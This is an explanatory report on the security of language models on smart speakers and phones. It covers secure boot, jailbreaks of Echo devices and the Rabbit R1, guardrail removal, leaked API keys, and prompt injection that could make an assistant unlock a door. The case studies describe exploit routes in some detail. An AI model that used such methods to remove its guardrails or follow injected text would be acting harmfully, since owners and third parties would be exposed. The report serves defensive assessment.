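# Security boundaries between cloud-hosted and on-device language models in consumer devices

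## Where the model runs and what needs protecting

Smart speakers, phones, web browsers and dedicated AI gadgets increasingly use language models to answer their owners. These programs have learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. Since questions and device commands can both be written as text, the same program can answer a question and write a command to a lamp. The model may run on the device's own processor, on a company's server reached over a network, or on both, and buyers can rarely tell which from using the product. The location makes a large difference to security because a company keeps control of a server in its own building but loses much of that control over a speaker once someone takes it home and opens the case.

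A security boundary is a point where hardware or software checks a person, a program or a piece of data before letting it through. A phone checks its operating system at start-up, a cloud service checks a login, and Android stops one app from reading another app's files. Each of these checks is designed to stop some attackers but not others, so whether a device is secure depends on what needs protecting and from whom.

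### Weights, guardrails and protected hardware

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that make it up, usually billions of them. Training sets their values, which are then stored in a file. Anyone who has that file can run the model and alter it. Running a model is called inference. The processor loads the weights, takes in the user's request and any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), and computes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On ordinary hardware, the weights have to be in memory in readable form while the model runs, even if the developer encrypted the file on disk.

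Developers limit what a model does with two kinds of guardrails, trained refusals and filters. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, added by training the model further until it declines certain requests. Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that inspect a request before it reaches the main model or an answer before it reaches the user. Apple uses both for the models behind its new Siri, with extra training in many languages and separate guardrail models for particular languages. Someone who controls the software around a model can skip a filter, but to get past a trained refusal they must either change the weights or word a request so that the refusal does not trigger.

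A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated from the main operating system, with memory that the operating system cannot read. Someone who has taken over the rest of the phone still cannot read a key that stays inside the TEE. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The chip carries a secret key from the factory, computes a short fingerprint of the software as it starts, and signs the fingerprint when a server requests it. The server can then reject a device whose fingerprint it does not recognise. Attestation only identifies the software, so a phone running approved software passes even if that software has an undiscovered bug or the phone's assistant is reading a malicious email at that moment. Both tools usually rest on secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running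 it, and secure boot has failed on real products.

"Jailbreak" has two meanings, and designers who confuse them end up defending the wrong thing. A device jailbreak, which Android users call rooting, changes a device so that it runs software its maker did not approve. A model jailbreak gets a model to produce output its maker trained or filtered it not to produce, usually through the wording of a request. Either can happen without the other. Rooting a speaker whose model runs on a server leaves the model's refusals in place, because nothing on the server has changed, and a user can talk a model into forbidden output on a new phone whose signed software is intact. But when the weights are on the device, a person with full control of the system can switch off the filters or train the refusals away without any clever wording.

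In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes text in a web page, email or file that the model wrongly treats as instructions. The user has typically asked for something harmless, such as a summary, and the device is running its intended software.

### A thin client: Alexa

A thin client is a device that records input and plays back answers while the model runs on a server. Amazon's Echo speakers, which offer its Alexa assistant, work this way. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the speaker itself listens for the acoustic pattern of the wake word, and it neither stores nor sends audio until it detects that word or someone presses a button. It then streams a recording to Amazon's cloud, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word. The cloud service transcribes the recording, works out the request and responds. For people who join Alexa+, the version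 built on large language models, Amazon turns on a mode that accepts follow-up requests without the wake word, which makes the wake word a weaker safeguard for them.

In March 2025 Amazon ended an Echo setting named "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* presented this as the end of local processing of voice requests. That is true of the audio, but Alexa's reasoning had never run in the home. Jennifer Tuohy, who covers smart homes for The Verge, explained in an interview carried by Alabama Public Radio's *Amazon smart speakers disable a privacy setting* (2025) that the Echo turned speech into text and sent the text to the cloud, which handled the rest as usual. The setting was also limited in reach. Amazon's old help text, quoted in the blog post *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, names three models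 that could process the audio themselves and several more that could use the setting through other devices on the home network. Even with the setting on, Echo devices sent audio to Amazon for calls, messages and announcements, and for teaching Alexa to recognise a voice.

On 28 March 2025, Amazon ended speech-to-text conversion inside the home. It had already been receiving the words, and from that date it also received the voice recording, which can reveal who is speaking and who else is in the room. Amazon said it made the change because new generative features "rely on the processing power of Amazon’s secure cloud"; according to Tuohy, it also said few people had used the setting. Customers can still choose not to save recordings, in which case Amazon deletes the audio after processing it but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that chat.

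A thin client is a device whose language model runs elsewhere, but it may still contain AI hardware and can control things as sensitive as a door lock. The Echo Dot that Amazon (2026) introduced in October has an AI accelerator on its chip, which Amazon says helps detect conversation and filter out background noise. The $99.99 speaker also has a built-in hub that connects to lights, thermostats and door locks.

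When the model runs in the cloud, its weights and guardrails stay on the server, where someone who takes the device apart cannot reach them. However, the server's operator receives every request.

### An on-device model: Gemini Nano

An on-device model's weights are stored and run on the consumer's own hardware. Gemini Nano is Google's on-device model for Android phones. According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini Nano*, an app never handles the weights. It sends its request to AICore, an operating system service that runs the model, keeps it up to date and applies safety checks to the input and output. Android isolates AICore from most other software on the phone, and the list of exceptions can change only with a full system update. AICore has no direct internet access, so even model downloads pass through a separate open-source component. It processes each request in isolation and keeps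 no record of the request or the answer afterwards.

These measures protect the phone's user from prying apps and, because the prompt doesn't have to leave the phone, from the cloud operator. They do much less to protect the model's weights from the user. The weights are in storage that the user owns, and the isolation rules are part of Android, so a user who replaces Android also replaces those rules.

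An app that uses Gemini Nano may also use the cloud. Google offers developers a fallback that sends a request to its larger Gemini models when the phone does not support Nano or when Nano cannot handle the task. For these requests, Google recommends protecting the cloud model with a service that can use attestation, and keeping sensitive system prompts on the server. Two requests from one app can therefore take different paths with different risks, so an assessor of a product labelled "on-device AI" should ask what happens to requests the local model cannot handle.

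### A hybrid: Siri AI in iOS 27

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026, the day iOS 27 came out according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). Its models run on the device and on the servers of Private Cloud Compute, where Apple (2026) promises that nobody, including Apple, can access personal data. Two parts of Siri AI work entirely on the device. The Spotlight index makes the user's own content searchable, and the App Toolbox carries out actions inside apps. Although the index stays on the phone, some of the content in it can still leave the phone, because a server model needs the relevant words from a message to answer a question about it.

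Apple built the current generation of models, its third, in collaboration with Google. There are five.

| Model | Size | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters | On the device | Standard on-device model |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion parameters, 1 to 4 billion active at a time | On Apple's more capable devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple gives no figure | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's own chips | General server work |
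| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple gives no figure | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Apple gives no figure; press reports say about 1.2 trillion | Private Cloud Compute, on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Using tools, complex reasoning |

The figure for Cloud Pro comes from outside Apple. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, gave it without qualification, while Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, attributed it to a Bloomberg report about the Gemini model that Google licenses to Apple. Sullivan also described Cloud Pro as built for Apple hardware, but Apple's account contradicts this. The difference matters for security because requests to Cloud Pro run on machines in another company's data centre.

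A model normally has to fit entirely in working memory (DRAM), because any of its weights may be needed for the next token. Apple instead stores AFM 3 Core Advanced in flash, the slower and larger memory that also holds photos and apps. Flash is too slow to fetch new weights for every token, so the model selects them once per prompt. A small block that stays in DRAM processes the prompt and picks a set of "experts", groups of weights suited to the request. The device copies these into DRAM and combines them with a core of shared weights to form a small, complete model. The selection is revised from time to time as the answer is generated. If each weight took 4 bits (Apple says only that it compressed the models substantially), the 20 billion parameters would fill 10 GB of flash, and the 1 to 4 billion active ones would take up 0.5 to 2 GB of DRAM. An attacker who can read and decrypt the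 flash therefore gets the whole model, whereas dumping DRAM during one request yields only a fraction of it.

Which of the five a person uses depends on the hardware and the country. *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* (Christoffel, 2026) lists the compatible products at release. In June, TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* reported that the oldest iPhone with Siri AI was the 15 Pro, and that only the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max had the features of the larger on-device model. In the European Union, Apple (2026) withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads but offered it on Macs. Apple argued that, as it reads the regulators' position, it would have to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps.

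### What needs protecting, and from whom

User data is the asset most people think of first, and assistants now handle a lot of it. Sullivan describes Apple's stage demonstration, in which Siri searched a user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, wrote an invitation with the recipe and prepared it for a group chat. The model's weights are the maker's asset and cost a great deal to train. Guardrails matter to the maker and to people the model might help someone harm. Service credentials are the keys or tokens a device uses to prove to a cloud service that it is allowed access. A stranger who copies them to another machine can run up the maker's bill or pose as the customer. Control over things outside the model, such as locks, shopping accounts and outgoing messages, also needs protecting, because a wrong output there causes a real action.

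Potential attackers have very different kinds of access. The owner has physical access to the device for as long as an attack takes. So does a thief, who may want the data on it. A dishonest reseller is a harder problem, because the next buyer may get a device with altered software and will speak to it at home. Used devices can also expose the previous owner's data. Amazon warns customers that a request to delete their data may not delete what is stored on the Echo itself. A malicious app runs on the device under the operating system's rules and looks for gaps in them. Someone who writes a malicious web page needs no access to the device, only for an assistant to read the page. The cloud operator doesn't have to break in, because customers send it their requests.

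Encryption protects well against a thief. But Sullivan points out that it does nothing against whoever wrote a web page the assistant reads, because the assistant has legitimate access to the decrypted data and the page's text reaches the model in the same stream as the user's instructions. The new Siri can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison, whom Sullivan cites, calls a "lethal trifecta".

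*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more formal scheme for on-device models. It surveys attacks on, and defences for, phone apps that include their own models, and sorts attackers by the point at which they intervene.

An input-level adversary controls what goes into the model when it is used, but does not alter the model or the device. The classic example is a photograph with small changes that make an image classifier name the wrong object. A model-level adversary gains access to the model file to copy or change it. The survey's example is an app that recognises traffic signs. The attacker extracts the app's model, adds a hidden rule triggered by a certain mark on a sign, and repackages the app. An execution-level adversary watches or interferes while the model runs, for instance by reading the weights from memory after the app has decrypted them, or by inferring the model's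 structure from the chip's power use.

The three often work in sequence. One study in the survey looked at Android apps whose developers had adapted publicly available models. The researchers identified the public model behind each app's version, built a close relative of that version, and used it to design misleading inputs. These inputs worked against 38 of the 53 apps. Having a copy of a model, or a close relative of it, therefore helps an attacker target people whose devices the attacker has never seen.

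Huang and colleagues also rank the three kinds of attack by how practical they are. They consider model-level attacks often the most practical, because anyone can install the app on their own phone and take it apart. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own phone but much harder on someone else's phone while it is in use. They rate input-level attacks as less practical, because users normally control what goes into the model by pointing the camera themselves.

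That last judgement does not hold for an assistant that reads other people's text. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, a stranger has written nearly all of the input. The input-level adversary then has the easiest job of the three, because there is no need to buy a device or take one apart. Most of the research covered by the survey concerns image classification, and the survey leaves prompt injection, model jailbreaks and assistants that act across apps to future work. Its scheme is sound for a language model on a phone, but each product needs its own ranking. The survey excluded attacks purely on the cloud side, so the scheme has no category for the cloud operator, and a hybrid product has to add one.

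Someone who attacks the model on a device has typically bought that device, so the maker has to protect the model from the device's owner, who is also the person to protect when the asset is their messages or front door. Copying a model has a wider reach than altering it. Speakers of the same make and model share the same weights, so copying them from one speaker exposes the weights of all of them, and the maker cannot recall the copies. An altered model affects only one speaker, unless the attacker passes that speaker on to someone else or finds a way to distribute the alteration.

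### The example speaker

The checks in the following sections use an invented hybrid smart speaker as their example. Its on-device model has 3 billion parameters, the same size as Apple's AFM 3 Core. This model handles timers, lights and short questions, and keeps working when the internet connection fails. The speaker sends harder requests to a larger cloud model, for which it holds a service credential. When asked, it reads the owner's messages aloud and looks things up on the web. It also has permission to unlock the front door. Either model can write an unlock command, which ordinary software on the speaker passes to the lock.

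The on-device model uses 4 bits per weight. Its size follows directly:

3,000,000,000 weights × 4 bits = 12,000,000,000 bits

12,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1,500,000,000 bytes = 1.5 GB

At 16 bits per weight, a common precision before compression, the same model would take 6 GB. A compressed file is slightly larger than the number of weights times the bits per weight, because it also stores scaling factors that the processor needs to interpret the weights. Running the model takes some additional working memory. Even so, the maker's entire on-device model fits on an inexpensive memory stick.

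| Asset | Attacker | Boundary that has to hold | The owner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and messages sent to the cloud model | Cloud operator, or an intruder on its servers | Limits on what the servers keep and who can read it | The person to protect |
| Data and account tokens on the speaker | Thief, or buyer of a used speaker | Encrypted storage and a complete factory reset | The person to protect |
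| The speaker's software | Reseller who alters it before the sale | Secure boot | The person to protect (as the new buyer) |
| Weights of the on-device model | Owner, or a competitor who buys one speaker | Encrypted storage, and a TEE while the model runs | The attacker |
| Weights of the cloud model | Owner | The network interface, which returns answers and never weights | The attacker |
| Guardrails of the on-device model | Owner | Secure boot, and a check that the weights and filters are the maker's | The attacker |
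| Service credential | Owner who wants the cloud model on another machine | Key storage in hardware, and checks by the cloud service | The attacker |
| Service credential | Malicious app | Isolation between apps and the assistant | The person to protect |
| The front door | Author of a web page or message | A check outside the model before the lock opens | The person to protect |

The table lists the owner both as someone secure boot protects and as someone it guards against. The signature check that stops a reseller from selling a bugged speaker also stops the owner from removing the guardrails or installing different software on hardware they paid for. The maker cannot use the signature to tell the two apart, because its validity does not depend on who installed the software. A design can separate them in other ways, such as letting an owner install other software only after the speaker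 has erased its credentials and started to show a permanent warning.

The front door is missing from the rows in which the owner attacks because the owner has a key and doesn't need to root the speaker to get in. The threat to the door is text from outside, and it makes little difference whether the model runs on the device or in the cloud. A hostile web page can reach either the 3-billion-parameter model in the speaker or the larger one on the server. In both cases, the lock receives the unlock command from a speaker that is running approved software, with a valid credential, on behalf of the right account.

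## Checking that the device runs only approved software

A manufacturer can program a smart speaker to require a PIN before unlocking a door, or to filter its model's output, but these rules hold only while the speaker runs the manufacturer's software. Secure boot is meant to ensure that it does, through a chain of checks that starts with code nobody can change and should extend to the assistant.

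Each check uses a digital signature. Before releasing a program, the maker computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. The maker then signs the hash with a private key that stays inside the company. The device holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. A valid signature proves that the program is the one the key's holder signed. The program may still contain bugs, be an old version, or have been written for a different product, and people who modify Amazon's devices have exploited all three possibilities.

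### From the chip to the assistant app

The second-generation Amazon Echo Dot and the Rabbit R1, a pocket-sized AI gadget from 2024, both have MediaTek processors and run versions of Android, so they start up in much the same way.

The processor first runs its boot ROM, code that the chip's manufacturer builds into the silicon. No earlier program checks this code, and nobody can change it later, even to fix a mistake. The boot ROM loads the first program from storage, the preloader, and checks its signature. Benge (2023) reports in *Rooting the Amazon Echo Dot* that Amazon's keys for this check are in the processor's eFuses, microscopic links that nobody can restore once the factory has burned them. If the keys were in ordinary storage, an attacker could replace them and sign a preloader that would pass the check.

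The preloader sets up the main memory and loads the next programs. *Rabbit R1 Boot Notes* (Buchanan, 2024) lists three on the R1: the main bootloader (Little Kernel), the software for the trusted execution environment (TEE), and a hypervisor, a layer beneath the operating system that keeps parts of the system separate. The preloader verifies each program's signature. Someone who can run an altered preloader can therefore skip the check on the TEE's software too, which puts anything the maker hides in the TEE at risk.

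Little Kernel then checks the Android boot image, which contains the operating system's kernel, but if someone has unlocked the bootloader, it will start an image the maker never signed. The stored record of whether the device is locked therefore needs as much protection as the images. Buchanan judged the R1's protection of that record ineffective. The device encrypts a hash of the record with a key in its hardware, but a service program that runs over USB will do the same encryption for anyone who requests it. Buchanan's notes mark this part as unfinished and possibly inaccurate.

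The kernel continues the chain with dm-verity, a feature that detects changes to the system partition, which holds the operating system's own files. It compares each block with a known hash as the device reads it. This check covers an assistant app that ships with the system. When an app is installed or updated later, Android checks the signature on its installation package, which proves that an update comes from the same developer as the version it replaces.

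Neither check covers files that an app downloads into the area for user data. A language model may well be stored there, because the maker can then update the weights without replacing the whole system. Altering the file would normally take root access or a bug in the app. But unless a program checks the weights each time it loads them, a device can pass every stage of secure boot and still run an altered model.

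When Benge changed one value in Little Kernel to make the Echo Dot run as unlocked, the chain stopped the speaker from starting because the file no longer matched its signature. Benge needed a flaw lower in the chain to get further.

### A flaw in the chip

That flaw was in the boot ROM. Kamakiri, an exploit from 2019, works on a range of MediaTek chips and lets someone with a USB connection run code before the first signature check. The chip then accepts an altered preloader, so every later check depends on a program the attacker chose. Rabbit built the R1 around one of the vulnerable chips five years after the exploit appeared.

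A boot ROM flaw by itself often gives only a tethered jailbreak. The altered preloader exists only in memory and disappears when the power goes off, so someone has to connect a computer at every start. Benge's jailbreak of the Dot and Buchanan's jailbreak of the R1 were both tethered. To make a change permanent, an attacker also has to get a later boot stage to accept altered software from storage.

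Buchanan left Rabbit's software in place to study it. Allan reports in *Going Down a Rabbit Hole to Jailbreak the R1* that almost nothing ran on the device itself. Rabbit's operating system was an Android app, and the AI ran on servers. But the R1 kept extensive logs, which included precise locations, Wi-Fi network names, and recordings and transcripts of everything it had ever spoken to its owner.

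A security statement from Rabbit (2024) said the R1's logs also contained pairing data, which linked the device to its owner's account. Someone who bought a used R1 and jailbroke it could have used that data to read the previous owner's online journal or trigger actions such as ordering food. Rabbit had no indication that anyone had done this. Until July 2024 the R1 had no factory reset, so customers could not properly erase it before selling it. Rabbit added one, reduced the logging, stopped writing pairing data to the device and prevented that data from being used to read the journal.

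The buyer of a used R1 was at risk too. Researchers at Cybernews turned off Android's boot check, permanently installed altered software on an R1, and warned that a seller could hide a back door this way. The device showed a warning at start-up, but according to heise online's *Root vulnerability threatens AI gadget Rabbit R1*, the researchers expected that an attacker could easily suppress it. They were also unsure whether the new factory reset would remove a back door. Their doubt is reasonable, because a typical reset erases the user's data but leaves the system partition unchanged.

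Allan wrote that Rabbit could not fix the flaw, while heise online reported that updates against it existed for other devices. Amazon's record suggests how both can be true. *Amazon*, an overview by the developers R0rt1z2 and Ivy, lists several products whose later production runs shipped with the chip's download mode disabled. The faulty code remains in those chips, but nobody can reach it over USB. On its Fire TV Cubes, which use chips from another manufacturer, Amazon also disabled the mode on devices already sold, through updates that burned a fuse. It did neither for the first-generation Echo Spot of 2017, and the mode remains open on all versions of that device.

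The Rabbit R1 has also run LineageOS, a community version of Android, which Belshaw installed in place of Rabbit's software in mid-2025 or later (*The Rabbit R1 is too cute to be e-waste*). Rabbit had by then begun to offer an official unlock, but it never took effect on Belshaw's device. Belshaw instead used a community method that directly edits the stored setting for permitting an unlock.

### An open bootloader or debug port

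A bootloader flaw can do as much damage, but an update can fix it. R0rt1z2, the developer who unlocked the Echo Show displays, describes a two-part method in Aftermath's *The Amazon Echo Show Obeys Me Now*. One exploit against the boot ROM or preloader makes it possible to write to the device's storage, and another against the bootloader makes the unlock permanent.

Amazon had patched both on the Echo Show 5 that R0rt1z2 bought. R0rt1z2 got around the patches with help from a stranger who owned an early demonstration unit with vulnerable software, and from another developer, k4y0z, who had found a buffer overflow while working on Amazon's tablets. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to it. This one was in a bootloader that had a valid signature from Amazon, in a service mode that takes commands over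 USB.

Android Authority's *I installed Android on an Echo Show* describes the unlock as a boot ROM exploit. But R0rt1z2 says the version owners now use attacks the bootloader, which is consistent with Aftermath's warning that Amazon could patch it at any time.

R0rt1z2 had no demonstration unit for the first-generation Echo Show 8 and tried installing the Echo Show 5's software on the device. The software ran, but without a picture. Amazon's signature evidently did not tie the software to one product, and R0rt1z2 used this gap to build an exploit for the Show 8.

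Attackers can also use debug features. Amazon's engineers built settings into the Echo Dot's bootloader that open a root shell and turn off dm-verity. A retail Dot does not accept the commands for these settings, but a Dot running Benge's altered bootloader accepted them, and some of the settings stayed on after Benge restored the original software.

Leaving out the USB socket makes unlocking a device more work but does not prevent it. The third-generation Echo Dot of 2018 has no USB socket, but its circuit board has test pads that carry the same signals. *Rooting An Amazon Echo Dot* (Posch, 2026) describes an owner who opened the case, soldered a connector to the pads and then unlocked the bootloader in a fairly standard way.

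Reports of which Amazon devices can be unlocked vary with their date. R0rt1z2 and Ivy wrote that nobody had a working exploit for any Amazon device released after 2020. In a comment under Hackaday's *Jailbreaking The Amazon Echo Show* (2026), R0rt1z2 pointed out that the 2021 Echo Show 5 has since been unlocked, but ruled out the second-generation Echo Show 8, which has a different chip. Duess (2026), in *TECHO5*, an entry on replacement software for old Echos, reported in November that no Echo made after 2021 had a public unlock. The lack of an unlock does not show that newer models are secure, since people have had less time to work on them and fewer are cheap enough to risk.

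### Old software with a valid signature

The Cybernews researchers found that the R1, which Rabbit launched in 2024, was running Android 13 with security patches from May 2023. Secure boot doesn't protect against outdated software, because Rabbit's signature is as valid on a system with known vulnerabilities as on a patched one. An attacker who exploits one of those vulnerabilities while the device is running doesn't need to alter the boot chain.

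Patches also protect less if a device still accepts older signed versions. Amazon blocked the exploit on two Fire TV Sticks from 2020 with an update, but R0rt1z2 and Ivy note that an owner willing to solder can reinstall an earlier version. The usual defence is a counter in protected hardware that can only go up. Each release carries a number, and the bootloader stops if that number is lower than the counter. Updates can also introduce vulnerabilities. According to the same overview, one release of Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android, created a new way to break into the Fire TV Stick 4K, including units whose download mode Amazon had already disabled.

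### A new circuit board in the old case

In July 2023 the developer Justin Alvey announced a "jailbroken" Google Nest Mini that could run its owner's choice of language models. Hackaday reported that he had replaced Google's circuit board with one he designed around an ESP32, an inexpensive microcontroller with Wi-Fi. The new board worked with the speaker's lights, mute switch and touch controls, and sent requests to GPT-3.5, a cloud model from OpenAI.

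Alvey's swap removed the chip that performs Google's secure boot. It was not a jailbreak, because secure boot did not fail and Alvey ran no unapproved software on Google's hardware. The swap also gave no access to anything Google had stored on the old board. A buyer would have trouble noticing it, though, since the case and buttons are the originals. Secure boot cannot protect against this kind of tampering, but a cloud service can if it requires proof of a key that only the original chip holds.

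### Where the model runs after a modification

Most modified speakers don't run a language model. They send speech or text to another computer, so they are still thin clients, with the owner's machine in place of Amazon's cloud.

*Speaker to Animals* (Leonard, 2026) describes a first-generation Echo Spot that Leonard's son, an engineer, rooted for their company. The Spot listens and speaks, while Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, runs on the company's own hardware. Answers take 400 to 800 milliseconds on average. *Alexa who?* (Mehta, 2026) reports on another Spot, bought for $4 in a thrift shop, that works with a small AI agent on its owner's PC. The third-generation Dot in Posch's article became a voice satellite for Home Assistant, a free program for running a smart home. Turning on a light took about a minute until the owner switched to a simpler speech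 recogniser.

| Device (release year) | Modified | Access | Result | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot 2 | 2023, Benge | USB at every start | Root access until the power goes off | None |
| Nest Mini | 2023, Hackaday | Open case, new board | Different device in the same case | Cloud (GPT-3.5) |
| Rabbit R1 (2024) | 2024, Buchanan | USB at every start | Root access to Rabbit's software | Rabbit's cloud service |
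| Rabbit R1 (2024) | 2025 or later, Belshaw | USB | Android 14 | Depends on the apps installed |
| Echo Show 5 and 8 (2019) | From late 2025, Hackaday | USB | Android | None built in |
| Echo Show 5 (2021) | 2026, Android Authority | USB, under an hour | Android, camera not working | None built in |
| Echo Spot (2017) | 2026, Mehta | USB | Android control panel | Agent on the owner's PC |
| Echo Dot 3 (2018) | 2026, Posch | Open case, soldering | Voice satellite | None on the speaker |

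Everyone in the table had physical access to the device, but the skill they needed has dropped sharply. Benge wrote in 2023 that an attack on the Dot would take considerable technical knowledge. The owner of the $4 Spot connected it to a PC and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a custom interface, and the agent gave instructions for each step, including the rooting. Belshaw also relied on a language model. Makers can no longer count on the difficulty of the procedure to deter many attempts.

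The exception to relaying is a port for the second-generation Echo Dot that runs a language model on the speaker itself. Daily News' *Developer runs 28M parameter LLM locally on Amazon Echo Dot 2*, an unsigned digest, gives the main figures without explaining how the developer measured them. The model has 28 million parameters and generates about 4 tokens a second on the speaker, which has 512 MB of memory. Speech recognition also runs on the Dot, so the whole process works without a network.

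Memory is not what limits this model. The digest does not mention the precision of the weights, but even at 16 bits they would take up little of what is available:

28,000,000 weights × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 56,000,000 bytes = 56 MB

Before a model can write its first token, it has to process its whole input, including the standing instructions that list the commands it may give. On the Dot, this caused a delay of 17 seconds. Because the instructions are the same every time, the developer kept the program loaded and stored the intermediate results of processing them (prompt caching). The model then only had to process the new words, and the delay fell to 2.3 seconds.

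At 4 tokens a second, the model can generate about nine tokens in 2.3 seconds, roughly the length of a command to turn off a lamp. The developer restricted it to short structured commands of that sort. A spoken answer of 60 tokens would take 15 seconds. Leonard's Spot uses a model almost 300 times as large but replies in well under a second, because that model runs on another computer.

A model this small could not hold much of a conversation even on faster hardware. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* describes a model of nearly the same size (28.9 million parameters) that writes simple stories at almost 10 tokens a second on a $10 microcontroller. The example speaker's on-device model is 107 times the size of the one on the Dot. At 1.5 GB, it would need about three times the Dot's memory, and if the time per token grew in proportion to the number of weights, each token would take 27 seconds.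 Old speakers can therefore run a local model that picks commands from a list, but they are far from able to run anything like Alexa+.

### What the owners gained

Owners of unlocked Echos gained a microphone, a speaker, often a screen, and a small computer to connect them to, but not Alexa's language models. A person with root access can read everything stored on an Echo, but Amazon had never stored the models there.

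Some owners of an unlocked Echo Show can still use Alexa. Android Authority found no way to run it after replacing Fire OS with Android, while Notebookcheck reported that owners had options for keeping it. The two reports probably describe different choices, since the unlock also lets owners add apps to Fire OS and leave the rest unchanged. An owner who does that can send Alexa requests and receive answers like any other customer, and Amazon can cut off the connection. Root access to a thin client can still be valuable if the device contains keys to the cloud service. 404 Media reported that Rabbit had left such keys in its code.

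If Amazon had stored a language model on these devices, the same unlock would have exposed it. The 2019 Echo Show 8 has 8 GB of storage, which has room for a 1.5 GB file. A single owner could then have made the model permanently public or removed its guardrails. Owners who wanted to do neither would also have benefited, because the assistant would have kept working after Amazon ended support. Encrypting the file would have made it harder to copy, but perhaps not much harder on a chip with a boot ROM flaw. As Buchanan understood it, Kamakiri allows an attacker to extract keys from the chip itself.

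### What an assessor should check

1. Find out which processor the device uses and whether its boot ROM has a published flaw. If it has one, check on units from several production runs that the download mode is closed.
2. Look for USB signals on test pads as well as sockets, and try the bootloader's service commands on a retail unit. Ask where the engineering and demonstration units went.
3. Try to install an older signed version, and software the maker signed for another product. Both attempts should fail.
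4. Follow the chain to its end. Alter the assistant app and then the model file, and see whether the device notices either change.
5. If any change succeeds, restart the device without a cable to see if it survives. Then do a factory reset and look again.
6. Read the storage after a week of normal use, and once more after a reset, searching for recordings, transcripts and account tokens.
7. Compare the date of the latest security patch with the date of sale, and ask how long the maker will supply more.
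8. Check that the mute button disconnects the microphone in hardware and that software cannot light the mute indicator by itself.

Benge found that software on the Echo Dot could not undo a press of the mute button, even with root access. But Benge also wrote a demonstration program that lit the ring as if the speaker were muted while sending a recording over the internet.

Suppose the example speaker has a sound bootloader but a boot ROM flaw that anyone can reach through test pads under the base. Someone with a soldering iron can then get root access until the power goes off, which is called a tethered jailbreak. This is of little use to a dishonest reseller, because the changes disappear before the speaker reaches the buyer. But an owner who wants the weights needs only one session. Copying 1.5 GB takes 50 seconds at 30 MB a second, a realistic rate for an older USB port. The service credential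 is much smaller and can be copied almost instantly, unless it is in hardware that never releases it. A maker who rates the flaw as minor because the jailbreak is tethered overlooks the risk to its own secrets.

A second flaw, in the bootloader, would make the changes permanent and also put the buyer at risk. The maker should then release a repaired bootloader, raise the version counter so that nobody can reinstall the old one, and make the factory reset install a fresh signed system as well as erase user data. These steps don't help with speakers altered before the update, because the altered software can ignore it.

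After Rabbit's changes, R1 pairing data could no longer be used to read anything, only to trigger actions. That was a reasonable fix for a device that plays music and orders food, but the example speaker has permission to unlock the front door. A thief or later buyer who recovers the token from the speaker's storage could send the unlock command from anywhere. A factory reset removes the token only if the owner remembers to do one and still has the speaker, so the maker has to cancel the token on its server as soon as the customer removes the speaker from the account or reports it stolen.

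## Protecting the cloud service from a modified device

Secure boot protects the software on a speaker, but a cloud server only receives messages over a network. An owner who has copied the speaker's credential and worked out the format of its requests can send the same messages from a laptop. Designers of a cloud service should therefore assume that every customer has rewritten the software on their device. If only the speaker counts its requests or checks the PIN, rewritten software can skip both steps.

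This assumption restricts owners less than it might seem to. An owner who has modified their speaker can still ask the cloud model questions, read their own messages and open their own front door, because their account allows all of that. The problem arises when a credential gives access to more than the owner's account does. In 2024, for example, Rabbit, the maker of the R1, lost control of five credentials that it used on behalf of all its customers.

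### Rabbit's five keys

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an outside service to identify the account to charge and what that account may do. Rabbit relied on several such services, and its developers had written the keys into the company's source code. On 16 May 2024, Rabbitude, a group of hobbyists who study and modify the R1, obtained that code. Rabbitude's *rabbit data breach* names four of the services: ElevenLabs for turning the R1's answers into speech, Azure for an older speech recognition system, Yelp for reviews, and Google Maps for locations.

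The ElevenLabs key was the most powerful. Whenever an R1 answered a question, Rabbit sent the text to ElevenLabs and received a recording for the device to play. According to Rabbitude, anyone with the key could download every answer any R1 had ever given, change the voice, or replace words in what all R1s said. They could also delete the voices, which Rabbitude said would crash Rabbit's servers and make every R1 useless. Rabbit (2024) replied that this would only have interrupted spoken answers for a time. Rabbit's claim that the damage would have been temporary is more plausible, because the company could have restored the voices. But devices briefly went offline when Rabbit replaced the keys, so a hostile outsider could have caused at least that much disruption.

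Rabbitude went public on 25 June. Rabbit revoked the four keys and said it knew of no leaked customer data or compromised systems. Rabbitude had not disclosed a fifth key, for SendGrid, which sent the emails for the R1's spreadsheet feature. The group had used it a month earlier to send a test email from Rabbit's domain, and Rabbit had not noticed. Rabbitude's *rabbit failed to properly reset all keys* describes how the group used the key again to email journalists while Rabbit was still investigating. 404 Media received messages from internal administrator addresses, which was hard to explain unless the group had access.

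Rabbitude said the SendGrid key also gave access to a complete history of emails, including customers' spreadsheets, and later edited its article to clarify how much email data was available. Rabbit said the key did not give access to old emails, but conceded that an attacker could have redirected customers' replies about their spreadsheets and so learned their email addresses and the changes they wanted.

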